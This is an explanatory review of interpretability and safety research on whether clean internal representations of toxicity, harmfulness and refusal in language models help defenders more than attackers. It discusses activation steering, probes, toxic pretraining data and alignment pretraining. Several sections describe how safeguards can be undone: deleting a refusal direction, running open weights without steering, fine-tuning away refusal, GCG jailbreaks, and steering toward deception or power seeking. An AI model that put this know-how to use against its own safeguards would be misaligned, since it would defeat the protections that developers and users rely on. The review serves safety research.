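# Do cleanly represented harmful concepts help attackers as much as defenders?

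## What does it mean for a model to represent a harmful concept cleanly?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and it writes by making one prediction after another. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from the open internet, so the model also learns to produce things like insults and may absorb facts that could help someone build a weapon.

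Developers can try to suppress harmful behaviour by leaving certain documents out of the pretraining data, by training the finished model further so that it declines certain requests, or by editing the model's internal state while it runs. Editing should work best when that state contains a clear, separate representation of whatever they want to suppress. Some training methods seem to give models clearer representations of harmful concepts than others do. Clearer representations could improve safety by making these edits more effective, but the same edit with its sign reversed strengthens the behaviour.

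### Activations, directions and probes

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. An *activation* is the list for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each of its activations holds 4,096 numbers.

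We can picture an activation as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A *direction* is a line in that space along which a concept varies. Activations far along the toxicity direction one way go with toxic text, and those far along it the other way go with inoffensive text. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts this way, and it holds better for some concepts than for others. Its best-known illustration comes from word vectors, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) writes an activation as $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where each $x_i$ is the strength of one feature and $W_i$ is that feature's direction.

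Researchers find a direction by collecting texts that show the concept and texts that don't, and recording the model's activations on both. The simplest method subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, which gives the mean difference. Another method trains a *probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. The probe's weights also form a direction, which may differ from the mean difference. Researchers often evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. A probe that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

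*Activation steering* puts a direction to use. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write it as

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,v,$$

where $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the direction scaled to length one, $\bar{n}$ adjusts for the typical size of activations at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. The weights stay as they were, so the effect ends when the steering does.

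### Why directions overlap

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. Language involves many more concepts than that. To show how a network can handle this, Elhage and colleagues trained very small ones on artificial data. In one case, the network had five features to store in two dimensions. When most features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two and let their directions overlap.

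This is called *superposition*, and it causes interference. When one feature is active, the features whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. Interference causes little trouble when features are rare, because two rare features are seldom active together.

There is a floor on how small the overlaps can be. For $\nu$ directions in $m$ dimensions, at least one pair must have a cosine (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) whose absolute value is no smaller than

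$$\sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}},$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$ as the number of directions grows. With 4,096 dimensions that is only about 0.016, so a large model has plenty of room for nearly separate directions. Real models seem to use it. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, examined the output matrices of four families of open models and found that the mean squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to $1/m$. Those matrices hold one vector per token, though, and a vector for the token "the" is a long way from a direction for toxicity. More to the point, in their artificial setting the frequent features ended up nearly perpendicular while the rare ones overlapped more. If that carries over to concepts in language models, a concept that developers have mostly filtered out of the training data would land in the crowded part of the space.

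Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a study of whether toxic pretraining text makes toxicity easier to remove, define a measure of this crowding for a single concept. The *entanglement* of concept $i$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|,$$

where every $v$ has length one, so that each product is the cosine between two directions. The absolute value is there because a direction pointing exactly opposite to another is as bound up with it as a parallel one: push along either and both concepts move. A concept is *cleanly represented* when its entanglement is low and a linear probe can read it.

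The measure depends only on the worst neighbour, so a concept with a single neighbour at 0.5 scores worse than one with fifty neighbours at 0.4, even though steering the second would probably disturb other concepts more. It also requires a list of all the other concepts, which nobody has for a real language model. Li and colleagues could compute it because their test model had only four dimensions and twelve known features. The floor for that model is 0.43.

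### A worked example, and a hypothesis

Let $t$ be the toxicity direction and $u$ the direction of some unrelated concept that nobody wants to disturb, say how formal the text is. The amount of formality in an activation $h$ is $u \cdot h$. Subtracting 4 units along the toxicity direction changes it to

$$u \cdot (h - 4t) = u \cdot h - 4\,(u \cdot t).$$

Removing 4 units of toxicity lowers formality by 3.2 units if the cosine $u \cdot t$ is 0.8, and by 0.4 units if it is 0.1. Adding 4 units of toxicity raises formality by the same amounts. Someone who can tolerate one unit of change in formality can therefore move toxicity up or down by 1.25 units in the entangled model, where the cosine is 0.8, and by 10 units in the clean one, where it is 0.1.

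Here the *defender* wants less of the harmful behaviour and the *attacker* wants more. Both want the model to stay capable, since steering that reduces the output to gibberish helps neither of them. Side effects therefore matter to both, and they can be large. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models up and down on seven behaviours, using settings chosen to lower scores on three standard tests by at most 3 percentage points. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems, which were not used to choose the settings, fell by about 10 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 settings individually showed a clear drop.

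In the simple model, attackers and defenders gain equally from a clean direction. Under this symmetry hypothesis, when a training choice makes a harmful concept cleaner, suppressing the behaviour and restoring it both do less damage to the model's other abilities, and the reduction is the same for each.

The arithmetic makes many assumptions about how models work, and researchers have tested some of them. Ong and colleagues steered three open models along roughly fifty behaviour directions each and had another model score the outputs on 67 behaviours. The effects were close to linear in steering strength, as the example requires. But the cosines explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements reached 23%. In 18–26% of the pairs where each behaviour clearly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B,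 a small Google model, toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Cosines can't predict opposite signs, because the cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is steered.

Raj's results are consistent with this. Across 1,176 measurements, the signed cosine between two behaviours had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of steering one on the other. When signs were ignored, the correlation was 0.04, effectively zero. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) tested this more directly by removing from one behaviour's direction all of its overlap with another's. Doing so would eliminate the side effect in the worked example, but in the paper's test, steering along what remained still induced the other behaviour.

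A likely reason is that the layers after the steered one transform the change before it reaches the output. When Ong and colleagues estimated that transformation from ordinary text and compared directions after applying it, the rank correlations of their forecasts rose from 0.14–0.28 with the plain cosine to 0.27–0.39.

None of this refutes the symmetry hypothesis, which is about the same concept in two differently trained models, because the experiments compare different pairs of behaviours inside one model. Even if cosines are poor at predicting which other behaviour suffers, they could still track how much suffers overall.

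Raj's results bear more directly on whether adding and subtracting a direction have opposite effects. A judge model scored free-text answers from 0 to 4 for how strongly they showed each behaviour. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the average was 2.29 without steering, 1.35 with the direction subtracted and 2.77 with it added. For refusal, subtracting lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding did not raise it (2.51). For hallucination, adding and subtracting both raised the score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Raj chose the steering strength separately for adding and subtracting, so the two were not equally strong, and used only 24 prompts per behaviour. Even so, a defender's success in reducing a behaviour is weak evidence of how much an attacker could increase it.

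### Changing the weights

Instead of steering a model, an attacker can *fine-tune* it, which means training the finished model further on a much smaller set of examples and so changing its weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are answers to imitate. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), they are pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Developers use both methods to teach refusal, and an attacker can use either to undo it. With low-rank adapters, this takes little compute, because the original weights stay frozen and training adjusts only a small correction to some of the weight matrices, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4%. An attacker who fine-tunes doesn't need to find a direction, so the cosine example alone gives no reason to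 expect that a clean concept makes fine-tuning easier.

Who has these options depends on their access to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, read and edit its activations, fine-tune it, and switch off any steering the developer applied. With a *hosted* model, users send text to the provider's servers and get text back. Only the provider can steer the model, and a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service can inspect the training data first.

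### Three things that "harmful concept" can mean

Toxicity and compliance with harmful requests are both *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in some way. The worked example fits propensities best because the model can show more or less of the behaviour.

*Harmful knowledge*, by contrast, consists of specific facts or methods, such as the steps of a dangerous procedure. How polite a model is doesn't determine how much chemistry it knows. Steering may make a model more likely to use what it knows, but adding a vector cannot supply a procedure the model never learned. More generally, Billa (2026) argues in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that no steering method can work where the activations don't yet contain the concept. Someone who wants knowledge the model lacks has to add it through further training or documents in the prompt.

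A model can also represent the *recognition and refusal* of harmful requests. In this case, it is the attacker who wants less of what is represented and the defender who wants more. The refusal direction separates activations on harmful requests from those on harmless ones, and it mediates refusal. If that direction is clean, an attacker can conveniently delete it.

A probe can also find that a model registers a request as harmful when the model may still comply, because recognition and refusal can be represented separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction for each and steered models on harmless requests, each followed by a question about whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer from no to yes. Steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at no, even though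 the same steering makes a model refuse ordinary requests. In a LessWrong summary of the paper, they add that the harmfulness direction can vary across categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more uniform, so harmfulness may not have a single representation. According to *HARC* (2026), a paper proposing a defence built on these directions, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions changes with depth, and in Llama 3.1 8B they diverge most in the late layers.

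### Reading a concept and controlling it

A concept is easy to read if a probe detects it and easy to control if steering changes the model's behaviour. A concept can be easy to read without being easy to control, because a probe can score well on any difference between its two sets of texts, including differences that accompany the concept but don't influence the output. In an exploratory LessWrong post, Maruyama and Pace found that probes for harmful prompts scored above 0.9 on a nearly untrained model, apparently because the probes could identify those prompts from particular words.

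Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the gap in three trained models. They built a series of directions, from one tuned to separate the two groups of texts to the plain mean difference, and compared their steering effects when each disturbed neutral text equally. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98. For truthfulness, steering along the best probe moved the models' answers only 21–64% as much as steering along the mean difference, which was a mediocre probe. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, so the size of the gap depends on the concept. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of models given conflicting instructions, the direction that separated the cases best scored 0.156 when used for steering, while an average of several probes scored 0.530.

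Whether a concept counts as cleanly represented also depends on the method used to read it. Billa compared a flexible, nonlinear classifier with the model's own output matrix, applying both to the activations of intermediate layers. Halfway through Gemma-2-2B, the classifier recovered more than 70% of the answers in each of five families of simple tasks. The output matrix recovered none, and steering at that depth had no effect. Across 24 other concepts, steering tended to work better when the output matrix could read the concept better, with rank correlations of 0.86–0.91. These tasks had one-word answers, so they are quite different from generating toxic prose.

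Other geometric properties do help with steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found, across 36 datasets, that steering worked better where the differences between paired examples pointed in roughly the same direction. A wide gap between the two groups of examples apparently doesn't make up for a lack of that consistency. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the gap and the quality of steering across 50 behaviours.

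This matters for the claim that toxic training data gives a model a cleaner concept of toxicity. Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in their four-dimensional test model. For Olmo-1B, the actual language model in their study, the evidence about the representation is that probes became more accurate, which means toxicity became easier to read. Steering experiments can test whether it also became easier to control.

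## Does training on harmful text make harmful behaviour easier to suppress?

Developers often filter toxic text out of pretraining data because models tend to imitate the text they are trained on. Li and colleagues suspected that this filtering could backfire. Earlier research had found that training a pretrained model to be less toxic only bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text, and that further training can easily reactivate them. If developers can't remove the concept of toxicity after pretraining, they might do better to let the model learn it thoroughly and then use the clearer representation to suppress toxic behaviour.

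### The toy model

Li and colleagues first tested the geometric part of this idea on their four-dimensional test model, a small four-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models). Its twelve features were sequences of symbols, four from each of three artificial sources. The researchers varied how much data came from one source and trained ten models at each setting.

Entanglement stayed well above the floor of 0.43. It averaged around 0.8 for features with plenty of data. Features from the rare source started higher and fell towards that level as their share of the data grew.

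In the toy model, a rare concept overlaps more with its neighbours than a common one does, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and extra data removes the difference. But this result gives no reason to think extra data would make toxicity more cleanly represented than ordinary concepts. The toy model's four dimensions also leave very little room for concepts, and crowding may matter much less in a real language model.

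### A language model trained on 4chan

For a more realistic test, the researchers pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on mixtures of clean and toxic text. The clean text came from C4, a filtered scrape of the web, and the toxic text from 4chan, a forum with very little moderation. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The amount of clean text stayed the same, so the total rose from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens as the toxic share increased. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

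General ability hardly changed. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, on which guessing would score about 25%. Models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% with 20% 4chan text and 31.4% with 25%.

To examine how the models represent toxicity, Li and colleagues trained probes on their attention heads to separate toxic from harmless statements in Toxigen, a dataset of text about 13 demographic groups. Attention heads are the components within each layer that carry information from one token to another. Average probe accuracy was about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The model trained with 4chan text also had more heads with unusually high accuracy. In a rougher check, the researchers listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best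 probe's direction. About 6 were toxic in the model trained without 4chan text, compared with about 11 in the model trained with it.

The difference of one percentage point is small, and it comes from the model with 25% toxic data, while the model with 10% had the best steering results. The increase in very accurate heads may matter more than the average, because the steering method acts only on those heads.

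### What steering achieved, and what it cost

That method, inference-time intervention, is a form of activation steering that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. Li and colleagues applied it at three strengths and had the models continue 3,000 prompts from Toxigen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic text. An automated rater, Perspective API, scored the continuations from 0 to 100. To measure side effects, they recorded the model's loss on ordinary web text, which rises as its predictions get worse.

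| Treatment | Toxigen: clean data | Toxigen: 10% toxic data | Real Toxicity Prompts: clean data | Real Toxicity Prompts: 10% toxic data | Loss: clean data | Loss: 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompting | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 24.83 | 20.09 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 8.19 | 20.41 | 14.28 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
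| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 13.33 | 7.11 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, by 8 points on Toxigen and 15 on Real Toxicity Prompts. When both models were steered, the one trained on 4chan data was less toxic at every steering strength and on both sets of prompts. Under weak steering, for example, it scored 16.25 on Toxigen, against 36.30 for the other model.

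Comparing the two models at the same steering strength is misleading, though, because strong steering raised the loss by 0.28 in the clean model and by 0.61 in the other. Weak steering raised it by 0.03 in both. Under strong steering, the other model's loss of 3.23 is equivalent to choosing among 25 equally likely next tokens, up from about 14 before steering. For the clean model, that number rose from 13 to 18. Some of the drop to 2.63 on Toxigen may reflect worse text, since the rater scores only toxicity, not whether a continuation makes sense.

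Comparing the models is fairer when steering has damaged them by similar amounts. On Toxigen, the model trained with toxic data does have the better trade-off. Weak steering gave it a toxicity score of 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, both lower than the clean model's under strong steering. On Real Toxicity Prompts the advantage is smaller. The model trained with toxic data scored 20.09 under weak steering at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model needed medium steering and a loss of 2.72 to reach about the same score. The advantage disappears with more steering, where the model trained with toxic data scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model scored 13.33 at 2.88.

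The losses also fit poorly with the idea that toxicity had become less entangled. A push of a given size should do less damage along a cleaner direction, but the damage was equal under weak steering and about twice as large under medium and strong steering. This doesn't refute the idea, because the same nominal strength may have produced a larger push in one model than in the other.

The gains could also come from estimating the toxicity direction more accurately. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that how well steering works correlates strongly with simple measures of the separation between two groups of activations, even after controlling for layer and dataset. In an artificial superposition experiment, the same measures tracked how closely the estimated direction matched the true one. Toxic pretraining data might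 therefore help researchers locate the toxicity direction without reducing its overlap with other directions. However, Bas and Novak's results cast doubt on the link between separation and steering, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without measuring entanglement in Olmo-1B.

### Prompts, further training and adversarial attacks

The benefit also appears without steering. Li and colleagues tried a prompt telling the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content. On Real Toxicity Prompts, this instruction barely changed the clean model's toxicity score (31.15 to 31.00) but nearly halved the score of the model trained with 10% toxic data (46.08 to 24.84), with no increase in loss. Perhaps a model that has read more toxic text has learned more about what the instruction rules out.

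The benefit of toxic data varied with the type of further training. After supervised fine-tuning, the Toxigen scores differed only slightly, at 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the model with 10% toxic data. After DPO, the scores were 38.86 and 27.45, and on Real Toxicity Prompts they were 29.67 and 13.02. DPO raised the loss to 2.71 in the clean model and 2.73 in the other, so the lower toxicity came with very little extra loss. The further training used general instruction and preference data, so training specifically against toxicity might give different results.

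Adding toxic training data helped only up to a point. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then climbed again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. After DPO, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15%, at 26.88, and rose to 29.34 at 20%. Li and colleagues don't identify the cause. One possibility is that the unsteered model keeps getting more toxic while its representation of toxicity improves less and less. The researchers advise developers to find the best proportion by experiment.

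GCG is an automated search for text that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, its attacks succeeded 80% of the time against the clean model and 82% against the model trained with 10% toxic data, so the toxic data alone gave no protection. Strong steering cut the rates to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the other. That gap between the models is 15 of the 200 requests, which could be chance. Strong steering also damaged the model trained with toxic data more than weaker steering did, and a model that writes worse text may comply less for that reason.

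### The half of the question that nobody measured

Li and colleagues tested only interventions that reduce toxicity, not steering or fine-tuning that increases it, so their results can't show whether the 4chan data would help an attacker as much as a defender. The results do show that an attacker can get a more toxic model than clean data would have produced just by switching off the steering. The experiments covered only one concept in one small model.

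Pretraining on harmful behaviour might help a defender, but an experiment on artificial data hints that it can also make narrow harmful fine-tuning spread further to other tasks. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the researchers pretrained small models on tasks that each had an acceptable and an unacceptable variant. They trained the models to use the acceptable variant, then fine-tuned them on the unacceptable variant of a narrow task. For tasks that were harder to learn, the unacceptable behaviour spread further when pretraining had included more of it. The ratio of the change on other tasks to the change on the fine-tuned task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. The researchers considered a test in natural language too expensive because it would require pretraining many large models.

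### Do other models show the same benefit?

The closest study to a replication used larger models and a different concept. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI systems. For one model, about 1% of the training data consisted of synthetic documents about AIs that deceive people, seek power or otherwise misbehave. The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios in which it played an AI assistant and had to choose between an acceptable and a misaligned action.

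Immediately after pretraining, the model trained with the extra documents chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, compared with 45% for the model trained on ordinary web data. After both models had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model with the extra documents had the lower rate, at 26.9% compared with 34.9%. On a second set of questions, for which the researchers had written no documents, the rates were 19.0% and 29.2% respectively. Tice and colleagues suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described.

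The result was the opposite for models that saw the documents only near the end of pretraining, which still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after the same further training. These models were also trained on only about a tenth as many of the documents, so the difference could come from timing, quantity or both. Each model had only one training run, and the researchers didn't test steering. They also couldn't explain why the misalignment rate of the model trained with documents throughout dropped sharply late in pretraining, before any fine-tuning.

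Filtering out most text about AI also lowered the rate after training, to 30.8%. Adding documents about AIs behaving well lowered it the most, to 13.2%. Those documents often describe an AI considering a misaligned action and rejecting it, so a model can learn what bad behaviour looks like without reading endorsements of it.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, reached a similar conclusion about harmful requests. They scored web text for safety from 0, the safest, to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different versions of it. In some versions, they rewrote harmful documents to explain the context and the risks. They turned the worst material into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, then turned those conversations into educational articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

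All the models went through safety training after pretraining, and all then refused nearly every harmful request. To see how well the refusals lasted, the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems, which tends to erode refusal, and measured the attack success rate again:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
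| Safest text plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral education | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues explain that a model with no experience of unsafe material doesn't learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but the safest text is also a narrower sample of the web, and they warn that training on it alone risks losing factual coverage. The five-point rise from filtering is much smaller than the later improvements, which came from text chosen to teach a response and so don't support adding raw 4chan posts. The unfiltered data was also largely educational web text, which contains far less abuse than 4chan.

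Their last addition, which is more directly relevant to representation, was to insert a special marker at random points in harmful documents so that the model would learn to associate the marker with harm. When the model later wrote an answer, a search procedure called SafeBeam discarded the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. The attack success rate fell to 8.4%, compared with around 30% when the marker was added only during later fine-tuning.

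Most of the same researchers then varied when these measures began. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on only safe text for the first 0, 20, 60 or 100% of pretraining, then added the modified data for the rest. With ordinary text generation, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before any further training. This supports the earlier finding about filtering, but it is not an independent replication because the data and models were similar.

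They also trained probes to separate safe from unsafe web text. The probes did best on the model that had the marked data from the start, and that model was also the safest when SafeBeam was on. But with ordinary generation, models that got the marked data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were safer. The model with the clearest representation was therefore the safest only when the generation method used that representation. Similarly, toxic data made Olmo-1B worse until the model was steered, prompted or trained further.

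*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering biological knowledge, argues that the benefit of exposure may be limited to propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. The paper argues that a model can pick these up from many kinds of text, whereas precise technical facts come from a small set of documents that a developer can remove.

### Can developers avoid creating a usable direction?

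If a clean direction also helps attackers, a developer might prefer to have no usable direction at all. Filtering like C4's doesn't achieve this. Strong steering cut the Toxigen score of the Olmo-1B model trained without 4chan text from 41.40 to 19.82, so that model still had a usable toxicity direction, although it was harder to use.

Research on factual knowledge suggests that a model may need surprisingly few examples to form a linear representation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 relations, such as a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's activation for the first item to its activation for the second. They then tested whether edits based on the map changed the model's answer as intended. Success correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the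 two items appeared together in the training data.

On average, more than 90% of the edits succeeded once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for a 7-billion-weight Olmo model, 2,000 times for the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, and 4,000 times for Olmo-1B. It didn't matter when in training the pairs appeared. Below these thresholds, a model could state facts correctly without representing them linearly. For example, stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average. The larger Olmo model named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time, but only 44% of the edits worked.

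Merullo and colleagues didn't manipulate the frequencies, and they studied only facts. Toxicity is harder to count than how often two names appear together. But if behaviours had thresholds of a similar size, a filter would have to be nearly perfect to keep a corpus like C4 below them, because it contains hundreds of millions of documents.

Directions for character traits also appear early in pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) examined 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. At each checkpoint, they had the model write text that did and didn't show a trait, then computed the difference between its mean activations for the two kinds of text. Usable directions existed after 0.22% of pretraining, and they may have formed earlier, since the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. The earliest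 directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, but adding them to the finished, safety-trained model still strengthened the traits. Later training, mostly the DPO stage, reduced some of the effects but didn't erase the directions.

The timing varied by trait. The direction for "evil", meaning a wish to harm or manipulate people, reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, fewer than any of Li and colleagues' models was trained on. The direction for humour still had little effect at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute the difference to how common and how simple each trait is in the training text. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) likewise found that different concepts become steerable at different points.

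Directions found early in training don't always work on the finished model. In Apertus-8B, a multilingual model, "evil" directions extracted before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished model, although later ones worked. A developer could perhaps keep a model from forming a usable direction for a rare or complicated behaviour, but this would be much harder for common forms of hostility.

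Developers may have even less choice about keeping a concept faint in larger models. Billa found that steering worked for 5 of 23 concepts in a Pythia model with 160 million weights and for 9 of 23 in one with 6.9 billion, although the gains had levelled off by 2.8 billion. Keeping a concept faint would also put the defender at a disadvantage, because a model needs some representation of toxicity to recognise it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, models got steadily better at labelling Toxigen statements as toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data grew.

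## Can the same direction be used to bring the behaviour back?

Li and colleagues steered their models away from toxicity but not towards it, so they tested only half of the symmetry hypothesis. Other researchers have steered models towards harmful behaviour, but an attacker who has the weights may not need to steer at all.

### Leaving the steering out

Steering happens in the software that runs a model and doesn't change the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights and runs them with ordinary software gets the unsteered model. They don't need to know the direction or have any data or extra computing power.

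Attackers who run the model without steering also avoid its side effects. If the developer added toxic text to the pretraining data and relied on steering to suppress the resulting toxicity, these attackers get the unsteered model, which Li and colleagues found to be more toxic than one trained on clean data.

A developer could make the shift permanent by building it into the weights, because subtracting the same vector from every activation at one layer is equivalent to adding a constant. But anyone who can estimate the vector can add it back, and the estimate should be easier if the concept is well separated. Further training, such as DPO, spreads its changes across the weights, so an attacker has to do some work to reverse them.

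### Steering towards harmful behaviour

An attacker can make a model behave more harmfully than it does unsteered by adding the direction instead of subtracting it. Bas and Novak tested adding directions for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts meant to bring it out and five meant to produce the opposite or something neutral, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. They used the mean difference between the two sets as the direction. GPT-4.1 then scored the steered answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. For comparison, Bas and Novak also prompted the unsteered model to show the behaviour.

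| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and power seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting for misalignment but did much worse for public figures. Bas and Novak argue that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply facts such as the details of Marie Curie's life. This fits the distinction between propensities and knowledge.

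Across all the behaviours, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompted ones, and their relevance to the question fell by almost half. As steering got stronger, the target behaviour rose to a peak and then declined, and misalignment behaviours peaked at lower strengths than stock characters did. Attackers therefore face the same kind of limit as defenders. Some of the apparent success may also reflect damage to the model. Hallucination rose by more than 60 points relative to prompting, but a damaged model makes things up anyway, and in Raj's experiments hallucination rose whether the direction was added or subtracted.

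In these tests, the size of the gap between the two sets of activations didn't predict how well steering worked (the correlation was −0.045). Bhattarai and Alhanai, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.76 across six models and 38 datasets. They measured separation as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\mu$ is the difference between the two mean activations and the denominator is the total variance within the two groups. A gap of a given size counts for less when the activations are widely scattered, and Bas and Novak's measure ignored the scatter. The outcomes differed too. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how fast a model's preference between two fixed answers changed with steering strength. Bas and Novak scored free text, and because they didn't subtract the score of the unsteered model, a behaviour that the model already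 showed would have looked easy to steer.

Separation relative to scatter therefore probably helps with steering, at least on multiple-choice questions. But it is a poor guide to entanglement, because a concept can be easy to separate and still share much of its direction with another. In Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data, where they knew every feature's true direction, this measure had a correlation of −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. The more accurate probes in Li and colleagues' 4chan-trained model are thus weak evidence that steering towards toxicity would have fewer side effects.

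### A good detector can be a poor control

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, compared directions for switching off refusal. They deleted each direction from the activations just before the model chose its next token, then counted how many of 240 harmful requests the model answered. One direction came from a probe that takes account of how activations vary within each group as well as how the averages differ. This probe was an excellent detector of harmful requests. On Gemma-2-9B, it had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.71 for the mean difference. Deleting its direction, however, did much less to stop refusals:

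| Direction deleted | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 9.2% | 2.1% |
| Random direction | 12.5% | 11.2% | 2.1% |
| Best detector | 23.8% | 16.2% | 2.9% |
| Mean difference | 51.2% | 32.1% | 15.4% |

An edit at this point in the network simply raises the scores of some tokens and lowers the scores of others. Deleting the mean difference from Qwen made "Sorry" less likely and "Sure" more likely. The detector's direction mostly affected tokens unrelated to refusal. An edit earlier in the network would pass through more layers and might behave differently, but Dang and Ngo make no claim about that.

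The direction is more useful here for detecting harmful requests than for controlling the model's behaviour. This helps the defender, because a provider can use the detector while an attacker who deletes the same direction gains little.

*Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete failure to control a model's behaviour. The model generates proteins as sequences of amino acids, and a protein counts as toxic if a separate classifier predicts that it would be a toxin. Probes could detect toxicity from the model's activations, even for species not in their training data. But adding the toxicity direction at every layer sharply reduced the share of toxic proteins, and so did deleting it at every layer.

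If the direction controlled toxicity, the two edits should have had opposite effects. Anyone who had tested only the deletion would have recorded a success. The proteins also became less like natural ones and less likely to fold properly, so the edits had probably damaged the model's ability to write proteins of any kind. Only a small part of the network responded as expected. The toxicity scores are predictions that have not been tested in a laboratory, and being a toxin is very different from being abusive.

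Adding a direction is therefore a useful check on a defence, but Li and colleagues did not include it in their experiments. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain their results under weak steering, which barely raised the loss, but it is a more plausible explanation under strong steering.

### Cleaning up a direction helped both sides, unequally

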